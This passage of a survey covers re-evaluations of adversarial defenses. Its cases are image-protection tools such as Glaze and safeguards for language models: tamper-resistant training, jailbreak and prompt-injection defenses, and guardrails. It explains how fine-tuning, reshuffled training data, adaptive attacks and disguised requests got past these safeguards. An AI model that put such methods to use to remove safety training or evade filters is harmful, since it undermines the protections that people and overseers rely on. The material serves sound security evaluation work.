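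Published accuracy figures should not carry over to each new version of a defense. Repairing a defense is normal in security, and the repaired version may be better than the original, but it is a different defense whose accuracy is unknown until someone measures it. If the figures did carry over, the defenders could answer every break with another change and keep the same published numbers, while the evaluator had to start again each time. Each break of Sabre took one line of code, but before writing the third, Carlini had to wait two months and then deal with a 300-line change.

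Conferences could avoid most of this by asking authors to deposit a frozen copy of the code and trained model with the final paper. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended releasing the model behind the published results and a single command that runs the complete defense on one input. A deposited copy would have quickly shown whether the paper's experiments used the rounding step. The defenders could still have released improved versions, each with its own description and test results.

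## Glaze: a dispute over when to publish a break

Glaze is a free program from the University of Chicago that makes small changes to digital artworks so that image generators can't learn the artist's style. In June 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that simple methods could bypass Glaze and two similar tools. Glaze's developers confirmed part of the result. The argument that followed was less about numbers than in the earlier cases and more about whether artists are better off with a protection that will probably fail one day, and whether researchers should hold back a break while people rely on the defense.

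### Perturbations that protect the image

To mimic an artist's style, someone trains an existing image generator a little further (fine-tuning) on a few of the artist's pictures. The generator can then produce new pictures in that style. The Glaze Project, the team that develops Glaze, says that artists lose commissions this way and that poor copies damage their reputations.

Generators such as Stable Diffusion compress each picture into a numerical code before learning from it. Glaze makes a copy of the artwork in a different style, then changes the original until its code resembles the copy's. It searches for the change δ that minimises

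‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖² + α · max( V(x + δ, x) − p, 0 )

Here x is the artwork, t is the restyled copy, and E is the part of the generator that computes the code. V estimates how visible the change is to a person. The second term is zero while V is below a budget p and grows as V rises above p, with α setting the strength of the penalty. A charcoal portrait can look unchanged to people while its code resembles that of an abstract painting. In *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, 93% of the artists surveyed rated the protection successful, and over 85% still did when the mimic tried countermeasures.

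In Glaze, the defender adds the perturbation and the adversary runs the model, the reverse of a classifier defense. The operator of a classifier can replace a broken model, after which attacks on the old one no longer matter. But an artist who has posted a protected picture can't change the copies other people have saved, and a forger can keep those copies until a better attack is available.

Artists were also already using Glaze, and had downloaded it more than a million times by the time of the 2024 study. Most of the classifier defenses that researchers broke in 2018 had no comparable users.

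### Two earlier tests

The first public challenge came from Spawning, a company that runs a scheme for opting artworks out of AI training. Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking* reports that the company bypassed the tool in under an hour, using eight paintings by Salvador Dalí. Spawning explained the method to the developers but did not publish it, so nobody else could check the claim. Its evidence was a few sample images, and it conceded that even the pictures generated from protected paintings looked like Dalí's work.

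A more detailed challenge, IMPRESS, appeared at NeurIPS in late 2023. Its developers shared their paper and code with the Glaze team. Shan, Wu and colleagues ran the code and reported in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that it had little effect for artists who were not already famous historical figures in the generator's training data. They also objected that IMPRESS relied on automated scores instead of human judges. Hönig and colleagues designed their study to answer both objections.

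### The 2024 user study

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Mist works similarly to Glaze, while Anti-DreamBooth was originally meant to prevent fake pictures of real people. The Glaze team keeps Glaze's source code private to make adaptive attacks harder, so the evaluators used the public program, which they ran at its strongest setting.

They chose five historical and five contemporary artists and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each. They tried four countermeasures, all based on widely available image-processing tools. One was a form of DiffPure, which here removes an artist's protection instead of an attacker's perturbation.

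For each artist, the models generated pictures for ten prompts, such as "a golden apple". Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each picture with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. Five raters judged each pair, answering separate questions about quality and style. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture made from protected art. At 50%, the protection makes no measurable difference, and near 0% it almost always spoils the imitation. Each cell below gives the percentage for quality, then for style.

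| Protection | No countermeasure | Best single countermeasure | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze 1.1.1 | 22.2, 30.8 | 39.4, 41.6 | 56.6, 51.2 |
| Mist | 9.0, 19.4 | 42.8, 44.2 | 62.0, 53.4 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6, 21.8 | 45.0, 44.0 | 56.6, 52.4 |

Glaze did worse than its own paper implied, even when nobody tried to bypass it. In that paper's study, mimicry failed in 4% of cases with unprotected art and succeeded in 6% with protected art. A picture made from protected art should beat one made from unprotected art only if the first mimicry succeeds or the second fails, so it should win at most 4% + 6% = 10% of comparisons. The new study measured win rates of 22% and 31%.

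The likely cause is a difference in fine-tuning. The Glaze team sent the evaluators its fine-tuning program, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper had named version 2.1. The evaluators used a standard public program with version 2.1, which produced better imitations from unprotected art too. Artists cannot control which program a forger uses, so a protection that depends on this choice is weak.

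The "best of four" column is less convincing than it looks. For each picture, it uses the countermeasure that human raters judged best, and the same votes seem to have been used to choose that countermeasure and to score it. Suppose four equally good methods each win 40% of votes. If five raters judge each method's picture independently and only the best-rated picture is kept, its average score is about 62%, purely because of chance variation in the votes. A real forger can also choose the best of several attempts, but the comparison picture came from only one.

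The best single countermeasure gives a fairer estimate. Its rates of 39% to 45% show that it removes most, but not all, of the protection. Only the combined column supports Hönig and colleagues' statement that their best methods match unprotected mimicry on average.

Their results also varied widely between artists. With the best single countermeasure against Glaze, imitations of one contemporary artist won 12% of votes for quality, while imitations of another won 54%. The first artist's style was hard to imitate even from unprotected work. Across all three tools, this countermeasure did about equally well on contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%), which answers the main objection to IMPRESS. For Glaze alone, the results for individual artists average 38% for contemporary artists and 43% for historical ones. The Glaze team had predicted a gap in this direction, but with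 five artists in each group it could easily be chance.

Most artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study that might expose the tools' limits, so most of the raters were not artists. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary viewers' opinions matter because those viewers are potential customers. That argument is reasonable if the concern is lost sales, but a professional may still see flaws that other people miss.

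### What each side shared

Hönig and colleagues gave the Glaze team a draft before publication, as Tramèr and colleagues had done with other defenders in 2020. Neither side has said how far in advance. Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study ended, so the evaluators checked it separately on one artist with a cartoon-like style. They judged the imitations by eye and found them almost perfect. The Glaze team had promised that version 2.0 would better protect this kind of art, but they also consider it the most vulnerable kind, so the check gives little evidence about how well version 2.0 protects textured painting.

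In its public reply, the Glaze Project thanked the evaluators for testing the tool rigorously and disclosing the results responsibly. It confirmed a significant effect on version 1 and "some impact" on version 2.0. It added that the best countermeasure removed detail along with the protection and often damaged faces, textured art and high-contrast work.

That last criticism rested on the team's own version of the countermeasure. When the evaluators later shared their code, the team updated its reply to acknowledge that the original produced better images. The team had underestimated the attack by testing a weaker version of it, much as the evaluators of stochastic activation pruning had drawn a wrong conclusion from a faulty copy of that defense. The evaluators could have prevented the team's mistake by sending their code with the draft.

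In its reply, the Glaze team also announced Glaze 2.1, which included what it called short-term changes to resist the new method. Wikipedia's *Draft:Glaze (software)* dates the release to 19 June 2024 and still listed it as the latest version in spring 2026. Hönig and colleagues write that 2.1 protects against the specific attacks they described. Neither side published a user study of 2.1, and the Glaze team's evidence is a small set of sample images. Hönig and colleagues published their paper at ICLR in 2025.

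### The case for publishing at once

Ben Zhao, who leads the Glaze team, criticised Carlini on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini (2024) responded on 24 June in *Why I attack*, arguing that researchers should give developers time to fix a flaw if the fix would stop anyone from exploiting it. He had given OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw that exposed ChatGPT's training data. If no fix can undo the exposure, he argued, researchers should publish immediately.

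He puts Glaze in the second group and compares it to a broken encryption method. A new version protects new files, but anyone who saved the old ones can now read them. Each day the break stays unpublished, more artists post pictures under a protection that doesn't work. He concludes that publishing as early as possible is "strictly better".

Carlini's own history shows that the rule should cover whether people can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, as well as whether developers can repair it. As a student he found a serious flaw in his university's enrolment system, which nobody was left to repair, and he kept quiet for four years. Students couldn't stop using the system, and no other university was likely to adopt it, so a warning would have helped nobody.

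### The case for waiting

In its reply, the Glaze Project defends imperfect protection and does not ask for a delay. It compares Glaze to spam filters and virus scanners, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. The team argues that artists are being harmed now and know they will have to update their tools. It also says the evaluators believe imperfect protection is worse than none. The evaluators' paper makes the narrower claim that a false sense of safety may lead artists to release work they would otherwise have held back.

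In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) give a stronger argument for silence. They imagine an unrepairable flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business, and they assume nobody will ever exploit it. If researchers announce the flaw, frightened patients may have the implant removed and lose its benefits. Someone who judges by consequences would keep quiet, while someone who puts patients' rights first would tell them. Kohno and colleagues don't choose between the two, but their example is a counterexample to the idea that an unrepairable flaw should always be published at once.

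The argument for waiting to publish a break of Glaze would be that many artists have to show their work online to earn a living, so they can't respond to the warning by keeping it offline. Publication also shows less skilled forgers how to get around the protection. A delay would at least postpone the harm to pictures already online.

### Testing both arguments on Glaze

Suppose a million protected pictures are online and artists add 1,000 a day. Waiting 30 days to publish the break permanently exposes another 30,000 pictures, or 3% more, but gives the first million 30 more days before forgers learn the method. Carlini's claim that publishing immediately is "strictly better" is true only if those 30 days are worth nothing, which would mean that no forger needed the paper.

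Delaying publication would probably have done little to protect Glaze's users. Spawning had announced a bypass in 2023, the IMPRESS paper was public, and the 2024 study used tools that mostly existed before the protections did. The implant example depends on no attacker ever appearing, whereas style mimicry was already common. A repair didn't require a long delay, since version 2.1 came out in the same month as the 2024 study. These facts favour early publication after a short warning, which is roughly what happened.

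The benefit of the warning is harder to establish. Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what's next* reported in July 2024 that requests for the invitation-only web version of Glaze had surged during the debate, with hundreds arriving each day. This fits the Glaze team's view that artists knowingly accept partial protection. But the article also mentions other causes, such as platforms claiming new rights to users' pictures, and some applicants may not have heard of the break.

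The user study gives some support to both sides. When forgers used no countermeasure, imitations made from Glaze-protected art won only 22% to 31% of votes, so an artist who would post anyway gets some protection from such forgers. But an artist who posts only because of Glaze takes on a risk that the tool mostly fails to remove. Nobody seems to have measured how many artists are in each group, which would do more to settle the dispute than another attack would.

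### Re-evaluations since 2024

Later attacks got around the secrecy of Glaze's source code by comparing pictures before and after protection, which anyone can do by running the public tool. *BridgePure* (2024) used a limited number of such pairs to remove both Glaze and Mist from 20 paintings by one artist, who had consented. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a system to recognise and subtract the perturbations. It detected 99.98% of pictures protected by NightShade, a related tool from the Glaze team, with no false alarms, and they report that it also works against Glaze.

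Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* (2026) that ordinary image-editing models could remove six kinds of protection without special training. They tested Mist but not Glaze. They also built their cleaning model into a tool that protects photographs of faces, to adapt its protection to the attack, but only about one in six of 17 pictures stayed protected. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) also reports defeating style protections, for three artists, but it measured style with an automated classifier, a kind of measure that Hönig and colleagues had rejected as unreliable.

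The newer evaluations also disagree with each other. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist, because in more than 85% of pairs raters preferred pictures made from unprotected photographs to those made from photographs LightShed had processed. They used the LightShed team's own trained model, and Murtuza Jadliwala co-authored both papers, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the method. But the test used photographs of cats, with only about 20 pairs per condition, and raters showed no significant preference for unprotected pictures over Mist-protected ones even without an attack. LightShed's poor ratings may therefore reflect damage it did to the pictures rather than protection it failed to remove.

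Researchers have also handled disclosure differently. Pleimling and colleagues informed the makers of the tools and published their code. The LightShed team published its paper but shares its code only on request, for research. Developers can therefore test against the exact attack, which the Glaze team could not do at first, but forgers cannot simply download a finished program. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that "we must let creatives know that they are still at risk".

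USENIX Security, which published both Glaze and LightShed, now asks researchers to address such choices. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), every submission for 2026 must include an analysis of the people the work could affect. For an attack on Glaze, the analysis would need to consider artists whose pictures are already online separately from artists still deciding whether to post, because publishing the attack early can harm the first group while protecting the second.

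## Language model defenses: re-evaluation without a fixed perturbation bound

Defenses for language models are meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks or following an outsider's hidden instructions. Re-evaluations of these defenses contradict the original claims about as often and as badly as they do for image classifiers. The conflicts are harder to settle because the tests rarely share a threat model precise enough for their results to be compared. In this section's main case, two safeguards for downloadable models failed when other researchers repeated the original attacks with the training data in a different order.

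### No equivalent of 8/255

Attacks on language models have no agreed measure of size like the perturbation bound for images. An attacker may send any text, and if the developer has released the model's weights, the attacker may change those too. In practice, each paper limits the attacker by setting its own budget of attempts, computing time or training steps. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found no common test procedure for the twelve defenses they re-evaluated. They followed each defense's original procedure and warned that the results are not necessarily comparable across defenses.

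The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. A model that refuses everything or produces only gibberish has a success rate of zero. Evaluations therefore also need to report how well the model handles harmless requests, much as they report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy. Papers also choose different harmless requests, and a filter that rarely blocks one set may often block another.

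### How two judges score the same replies

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, which a program can check. With a language model, someone has to read the reply and decide whether it is harmful, and this judge is often another language model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on one defense produces these replies to 100 harmful requests:

| Reply | Number | Judge A | Judge B |
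|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 40 | Failure | Failure |
| Agrees to help but says nothing usable | 30 | Success | Failure |
| Gives vague or partial help | 18 | Success | Failure |
| Gives complete and correct help | 12 | Success | Success |

Judge A reports a success rate of 60% and judge B reports 12%. Both read the replies correctly but define success differently, and a results table may not include the definition used.

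Judges also make mistakes. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

reported rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

If 5% of attack attempts succeed, a judge that flags 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures reports a 14% success rate, and about two thirds of the attempts it flags are false alarms. A more cautious judge that flags 60% of the successes and 1% of the failures reports 4%.

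A judge that wrongly counts failed attacks as successes can make a language model look less robust than it is, so accepting the result least favourable to the defense is less reliable here. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand for this reason. Saving the model's replies also helps, because another group can rescore them without repeating the attack.

### Two safeguards against fine-tuning

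An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, so its developer can't monitor users or filter their requests. A few steps of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) are enough to remove a model's ordinary refusals. Two methods published in 2024 are meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning.

Domenic Rosati and others proposed Representation Noising (RepNoise), which trains a model until its internal activity on harmful questions resembles random noise. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

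Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), mainly to keep a model from using knowledge relevant to weapons. TAR first scrambles the model's internal activity on such material. It then applies a form of adversarial training in which the simulated attacks change the weights instead of the input. The program repeatedly fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures the result, and adjusts the original weights θ to minimise

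λ₁ · average over attacks of L( attack(θ) ) + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L is low if the attacked model is still as unsure as possible about the restricted text, and R penalises any loss of ordinary abilities. When Tamirisa and colleagues instead chose an L that rewarded the model for making the attacker's training loss high, that loss rose only in the first few steps and then quickly fell.

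They measured restricted knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The unprotected model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. With TAR, accuracy averaged 31.3% across 28 attacks, and the paper claimed that TAR could resist "thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

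### The same attacks, repeated

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the released versions of both models. They started with the defenders' code and used only fine-tuning attacks, the kind the defenders claimed both models could withstand.

RepNoise's code always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates in RepNoise's main evaluation, the worst of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as a model without the defense. They also ran three attacks from the TAR paper five times each. The paper had reported that two failed completely and the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. The best run of each attack reached more than 60%.

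The published figures all fell within the range of the new runs, so the defenders had reported real results. But an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best model. Random restarts had exposed the weakness of adversarial logit pairing in a similar way in 2018.

Attacks also generally succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the defense teams' own fine-tuning programs with a widely used public one. RepNoise's program had trained the model partly on the blank padding that fills out short examples, which probably weakened the attacks run with it. 75.3% of RepNoise's test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it, so it is hard to tell which side the overlap favoured.

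A small change to the training schedule made the attack on TAR succeed reliably with almost no additional computation. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, which can ruin the model before it recovers the restricted abilities. If so, TAR resembles gradient masking in image classifiers. Their other results fit this explanation. Both models largely recovered the restricted abilities after fine-tuning on data without any restricted material, so the defenses had probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

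### An average over 28 attacks

The TAR paper had itself reported that a common form of fine-tuning that takes less compute largely broke the defense. But only two of the 28 attacks used it, and the main results were averages over all 28. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 27% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 29.7%, which looks like a successful defense even though an attacker could use either of those two to recover nearly all the accuracy the defense removed. Evaluators of image classifiers avoid this problem by taking the best attack on each image before they average.

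The 28 attacks were also not very varied, since 20 of them fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. When one type of attack broke an early version of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues added a short form of it to the training. This reduced accuracy after that type of attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, and average accuracy across all attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. This is good evidence that TAR can be patched against a known attack, but it also means that the average partly measures resistance to attacks the developers had prepared for.

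### The answer format and the side effects

One of the failures required no fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test compares the scores a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the highest as its answer. The first TAR model did about as well as guessing on this test. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format that the original model was built for, the TAR model mostly replied in free text. They had GPT-4o and human readers pick out its answers, and accuracy rose above 45%. The model still had much of the tested knowledge, which the standard scoring had missed.

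On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues announced that the likely cause was restricted material in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. They cleaned the data, trained a second model by the same method and asked people to use it instead. The second model scored near 25% in either format. Qi and colleagues had used this model, at the developers' request, for the repeated attacks described above, so cleaner data had not made TAR less sensitive to the order of the examples.

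They also ran both models on a wider set of tests than the TAR paper had. All figures are percentages.

| Test | No safeguard | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity (low is the aim) | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
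| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The TAR paper reported a loss of about ten points in general knowledge. The losses in mathematics and programming are far larger, and the second model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. A low biosecurity score is less impressive in a model this damaged. TAR also made the model more willing to answer other harmful requests, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of its earlier refusal training.

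The bottom two rows also give some idea of how much the scoring matters. The unprotected model complied with 22.2% of requests on one benchmark and 4.3% on the other. HEx-PHI counts a reply only if GPT-4 gives it the highest of five harmfulness ratings, while SORRY-Bench's judge marks each reply safe or unsafe. The benchmarks also use different requests, so the judges explain only part of the gap.

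### The developers' replies

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper in February 2025. In an appendix, they confirm that TAR's robustness at 1,000 steps depends on the order of the data. They explain that they had missed this because a software library replaced their chosen random seeds with a default, so their tests used data orders that had already appeared in training. The revised paper claims robustness to hundreds of steps rather than thousands. It repeats each attack with three seeds, uses 500 steps by default and reports an average accuracy of 35.2% over 26 attacks.

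This dispute ended much better than the one over Sabre, where the defenders changed their code without describing the changes. The defenders and evaluators of TAR published matching accounts of the error, and each group thanked the other. The new claim is modest, though. TAR's threat model allows the attacker 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and going from 500 steps to 1,000 only doubles a small amount of compute. The revised paper still averages over attacks, and it acknowledges that TAR's robustness varies against the form of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

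RepNoise's developers don't appear to have published a reply, though Rosati commented on the manuscript. Qi and colleagues had checked with both teams that their re-implementations were correct. Rosati and others had warned in the original paper that high learning rates could break RepNoise, but the new failures occurred at learning rates they had reported as safe.

### Twelve defenses re-tested

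In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, tested a wider range of twelve defenses. Some address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model. Others address prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user. The defenses use four kinds of technique, including special instructions to the model and training on known attacks.

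For each defense, the evaluators adapted whichever of their methods seemed most likely to work. They used automated methods and also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Two defenses against prompt injection provide the cleanest comparison. Spotlighting marks parts of the text so the model can tell which to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues tested both on one public benchmark. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Only the attack changed, so differences in judges or test questions can't explain the gap.

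The contest is harder to interpret. Participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but the two defenses can't be ranked from these counts without the number of attempts. The counts do show that people could find attacks by hand. With images, simple programs had easily beaten human attackers, so researchers could repeat an evaluation exactly. A contest's results depend on who takes part, so another group may not get the same ones. It can still check the successful attacks by sending the saved prompts to the defended model again.

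Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a large computing budget to test whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. This is a fair test of a claim to prevent attacks. But a defense that made attacks take ten times as much computing could score just as badly as one that did nothing, and they leave measuring that difference to later work. The developers of the twelve defenses do not appear to have published replies.

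### Refuted claims and narrow ones

A re-evaluation outside a claim's threat model doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the claim covers less than readers assumed. Qi and colleagues did refute the claim that TAR withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, because they used attacks from TAR's own paper. The 1% attack success rate for Spotlighting is still correct for the benchmark's fixed attacks, but would be wrong if presented as the success rate of prompt injection in general.

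Later work on open-weight models considers attacks outside the defenses' original claims. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that safeguards of this kind also fail against simpler methods that involve no fine-tuning. The TAR and RepNoise papers never claimed protection against such methods, so these failures would not contradict either paper. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that a claim of resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow to be of much use, because people who run a model on their own computers may not need to change its weights. This objection concerns the choice of threat model, so measuring robustness to fine-tuning cannot resolve it.

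Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, placed seven safeguards around a language model and attacked each with a method that took the safeguard into account. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. A guard model, which classifies requests and replies as safe or unsafe, reduced this to 3%. Another reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that their test was harder than those the safeguards' developers had set, and that their results are "not a correction of the original papers".

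The same caution applies to the guard model's 3%. A different kind of attack got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget, so a larger budget does not guarantee a stronger test. The 3% figure reflects the particular attack used more than the guard's overall strength. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the attacker, the protected model and the other safeguards around it.

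They also tested whether results for single safeguards can predict what a combination will do. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the pair lets through

p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

If p₁ and p₂ are both 30%, the pair lets through 9% when the failures are unrelated and about 20% when ρ is 0.5. Multiplying the two published rates gives the lower figure because it assumes that ρ is zero. In the experiments, estimates built from single safeguards were too low wherever the data were precise enough to tell. The estimated refusal rate for harmless requests was also too low. The full set of safeguards was estimated to refuse 60% of them but refused 83%, although several of the filters had been set to block only 1% of ordinary instructions.

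### What a guardrail is allowed to read

A measured benefit can also be wrong because the test gave the defense information it would never have in use. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) examined guardrails, which are filters that check a request before the model sees it. If a request gets no answer, either the guardrail blocked it or the model refused it, and most papers credit both to the guardrail. Blocks are easy to tell from refusals because a guardrail's block always has the same wording. The table gives results for one text-only guardrail in front of two models, with 100 requests per test.

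| What the guardrail reads | Blocked by guardrail | Refused by model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a placeholder, because the request is inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Unlike the first two situations, the third can't occur in practice, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the original. Attack success fell to 1% in the third situation, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail read what the attacker had sent.

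The effect was also large for ECSO, a defense that checks a model's answer and can write a new one from a caption of the image. Its largest measured benefit was a 63-point drop in attack success when it could read the plain request. With the disguised request, the drop was 3 points and not statistically significant. The 63-point drop does not describe ECSO's performance in a deployed system, because no deployed system would meet the conditions under which it was measured. These results do not refute ECSO's original paper, since they come from a new test with disguised requests.

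Zhang, Guan and colleagues limit their claim in a similar way. They measured whether refusals came from the guardrail or the model, not whether the whole system was safe. A system whose guardrail blocks nothing may still be safe if the model refuses on its own. For example, one text-only guardrail blocked none of 100 requests hidden in images, but the model behind it refused 91 of them.

They traced the error to released evaluation code. The reference program has a single field for the prompt, so it can't distinguish the attacker's prompt from the original request in the benchmark. Four other released programs and the benchmark have the same problem. Evaluators who copy the code unchanged will copy the error too, so two groups can report matching results that are both wrong.

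## Where corrections are recorded

Readers who want to know whether a defense works usually start with the paper that proposed it, which rarely mentions later failures. For example, the abstract of *Adversarial Logit Pairing* and the workshop page for *Ensemble everything everywhere* still give the original figures. Corrections appear elsewhere, in places that differ in who can add to them and how likely readers of the original paper are to find them.

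### Preprints, code, comments and attack papers

A preprint server lets authors post a new version of their paper and keeps the old ones. This works well when the authors accept they were wrong. TAR's developers lowered their claim from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds this way, and the evaluators of *Ensemble everything everywhere* replaced their faulty figures with a merged report. But only the authors can revise a preprint, so the claim stays as it was if they reject a break or have moved on to other work.

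Code repositories keep a dated history of every change, and anyone can report a problem on most of them. The history is only useful if readers know which version produced the published accuracy, and readers didn't know this for Sabre. People who read only the paper won't see the history or the problem reports.

Comments on OpenReview are faster. ICLR lets any researcher comment publicly on a submission during the review period, and the first public challenge to *Ensemble everything everywhere* was an OpenReview comment. In *Position*, which calls for a new conference track for refutations, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that such comments are hard to find and carry little weight because no independent expert checks them. They describe an ICLR 2025 submission that Schaeffer accused, in a public comment, of suppressing contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees a paper's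 review, rejected it but was overruled, and the conference selected it for a Spotlight. This is the commenter's account, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that such anecdotes probably have another side.

Most breaks appear in separate attack papers, which have room for the full evidence and let reviewers check it. The attack paper cites the defense, but the defense paper's page has no link back, so readers have to search for later work. Blog posts have the same problem and are not reviewed. Schaeffer and colleagues call arguments on blogs and social media "digital frontier justice", because the outcome can depend on how many followers each side has.

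### What the conferences' rules cover

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors who discover an error before the final version of their paper appears to promptly tell the program chairs and either correct the paper or retract it. The rule doesn't cover errors found after publication, which is when most breaks happen. In 2025, ICML told authors that after the deadline for final versions they could no longer withdraw an accepted paper, but could still retract it under a separate policy.

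ICML papers appear in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR). According to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone with a GitHub account can propose a fix for a clear typo, such as an abstract that doesn't match the PDF, but changing the PDF itself requires permission from the volume's editor. Proposing a typo fix doesn't help with a refuted accuracy figure, because the abstract and the PDF usually agree on it.

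NeurIPS asks authors not to make substantial changes to an accepted paper in its final version, with a rule of thumb of at most 10% new or changed content. A defender who learns after acceptance but before publication that the defense has been broken therefore has little room to rewrite the paper. Another NeurIPS policy lets the conference share information about a submission and its reviews with other conferences, even after publication. That policy is about academic integrity, and testing a defense honestly but too weakly isn't misconduct.

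Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from the NeurIPS 2025 guides for reviewers and chairs that the conference can't make authors withdraw an accepted paper. They add that the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no way for authors or trusted outsiders to attach an erratum. They attribute this to conferences being temporary events, whereas journals have permanent editors who can publish a correction or force a retraction. Carlini's experience fits that explanation, since his appeal to the program chairs over Sabre produced nothing he could evaluate.

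Some publishers of conference papers have fuller rules. The ACM, a large computing society, distinguishes six actions: withdrawal, correction, corrected version of record, notice of concern, retraction and removal. Its policy defines who decides on each and allows appeals. The ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, describes a simpler scheme in *Requesting Corrections*. An erratum is a note to read alongside the original, a revision replaces the original, and a retraction is for serious errors that a correction can't repair.

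Most of the disputed papers need a link to the lower accuracy found on re-evaluation rather than a retraction, because the accuracy they reported is usually still a valid upper limit. Sabre is an exception because its reported result at ε = 0.5 is impossible, and its authors need to correct it.

### How RobustBench enters a result

Many of the defenders had compared their defenses with others on RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. It grew out of a smaller leaderboard for AutoAttack. An earlier site, RobustML, had collected claims about defenses and outside evaluations of them. It ran no attacks of its own and relied on volunteers to submit evaluations. Croce and colleagues explain that volunteers did not submit them often enough to keep the site current.

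Every verified RobustBench entry has at least one result that the defense's developers didn't produce, because the RobustBench team runs a standard test, AutoAttack, itself. A defender requests an entry by filling in a form in the project's code repository. The defense needs a public paper, and the defender has to share the trained weights, at least privately. The team runs each of AutoAttack's four attacks only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. Defenders who haven't shared their weights may submit their own AutoAttack result for a temporary entry, which the team marks "unverified" and may delete if it never receives the weights.

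Three kinds of defense can't enter:

- **Classifiers whose gradient is zero**, for instance because they round their inputs. A substitute gradient has to suit the particular defense, so no standard test can supply it.
- **Classifiers that use randomness**, for which even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- **Classifiers that solve an optimization problem for every image.** Computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

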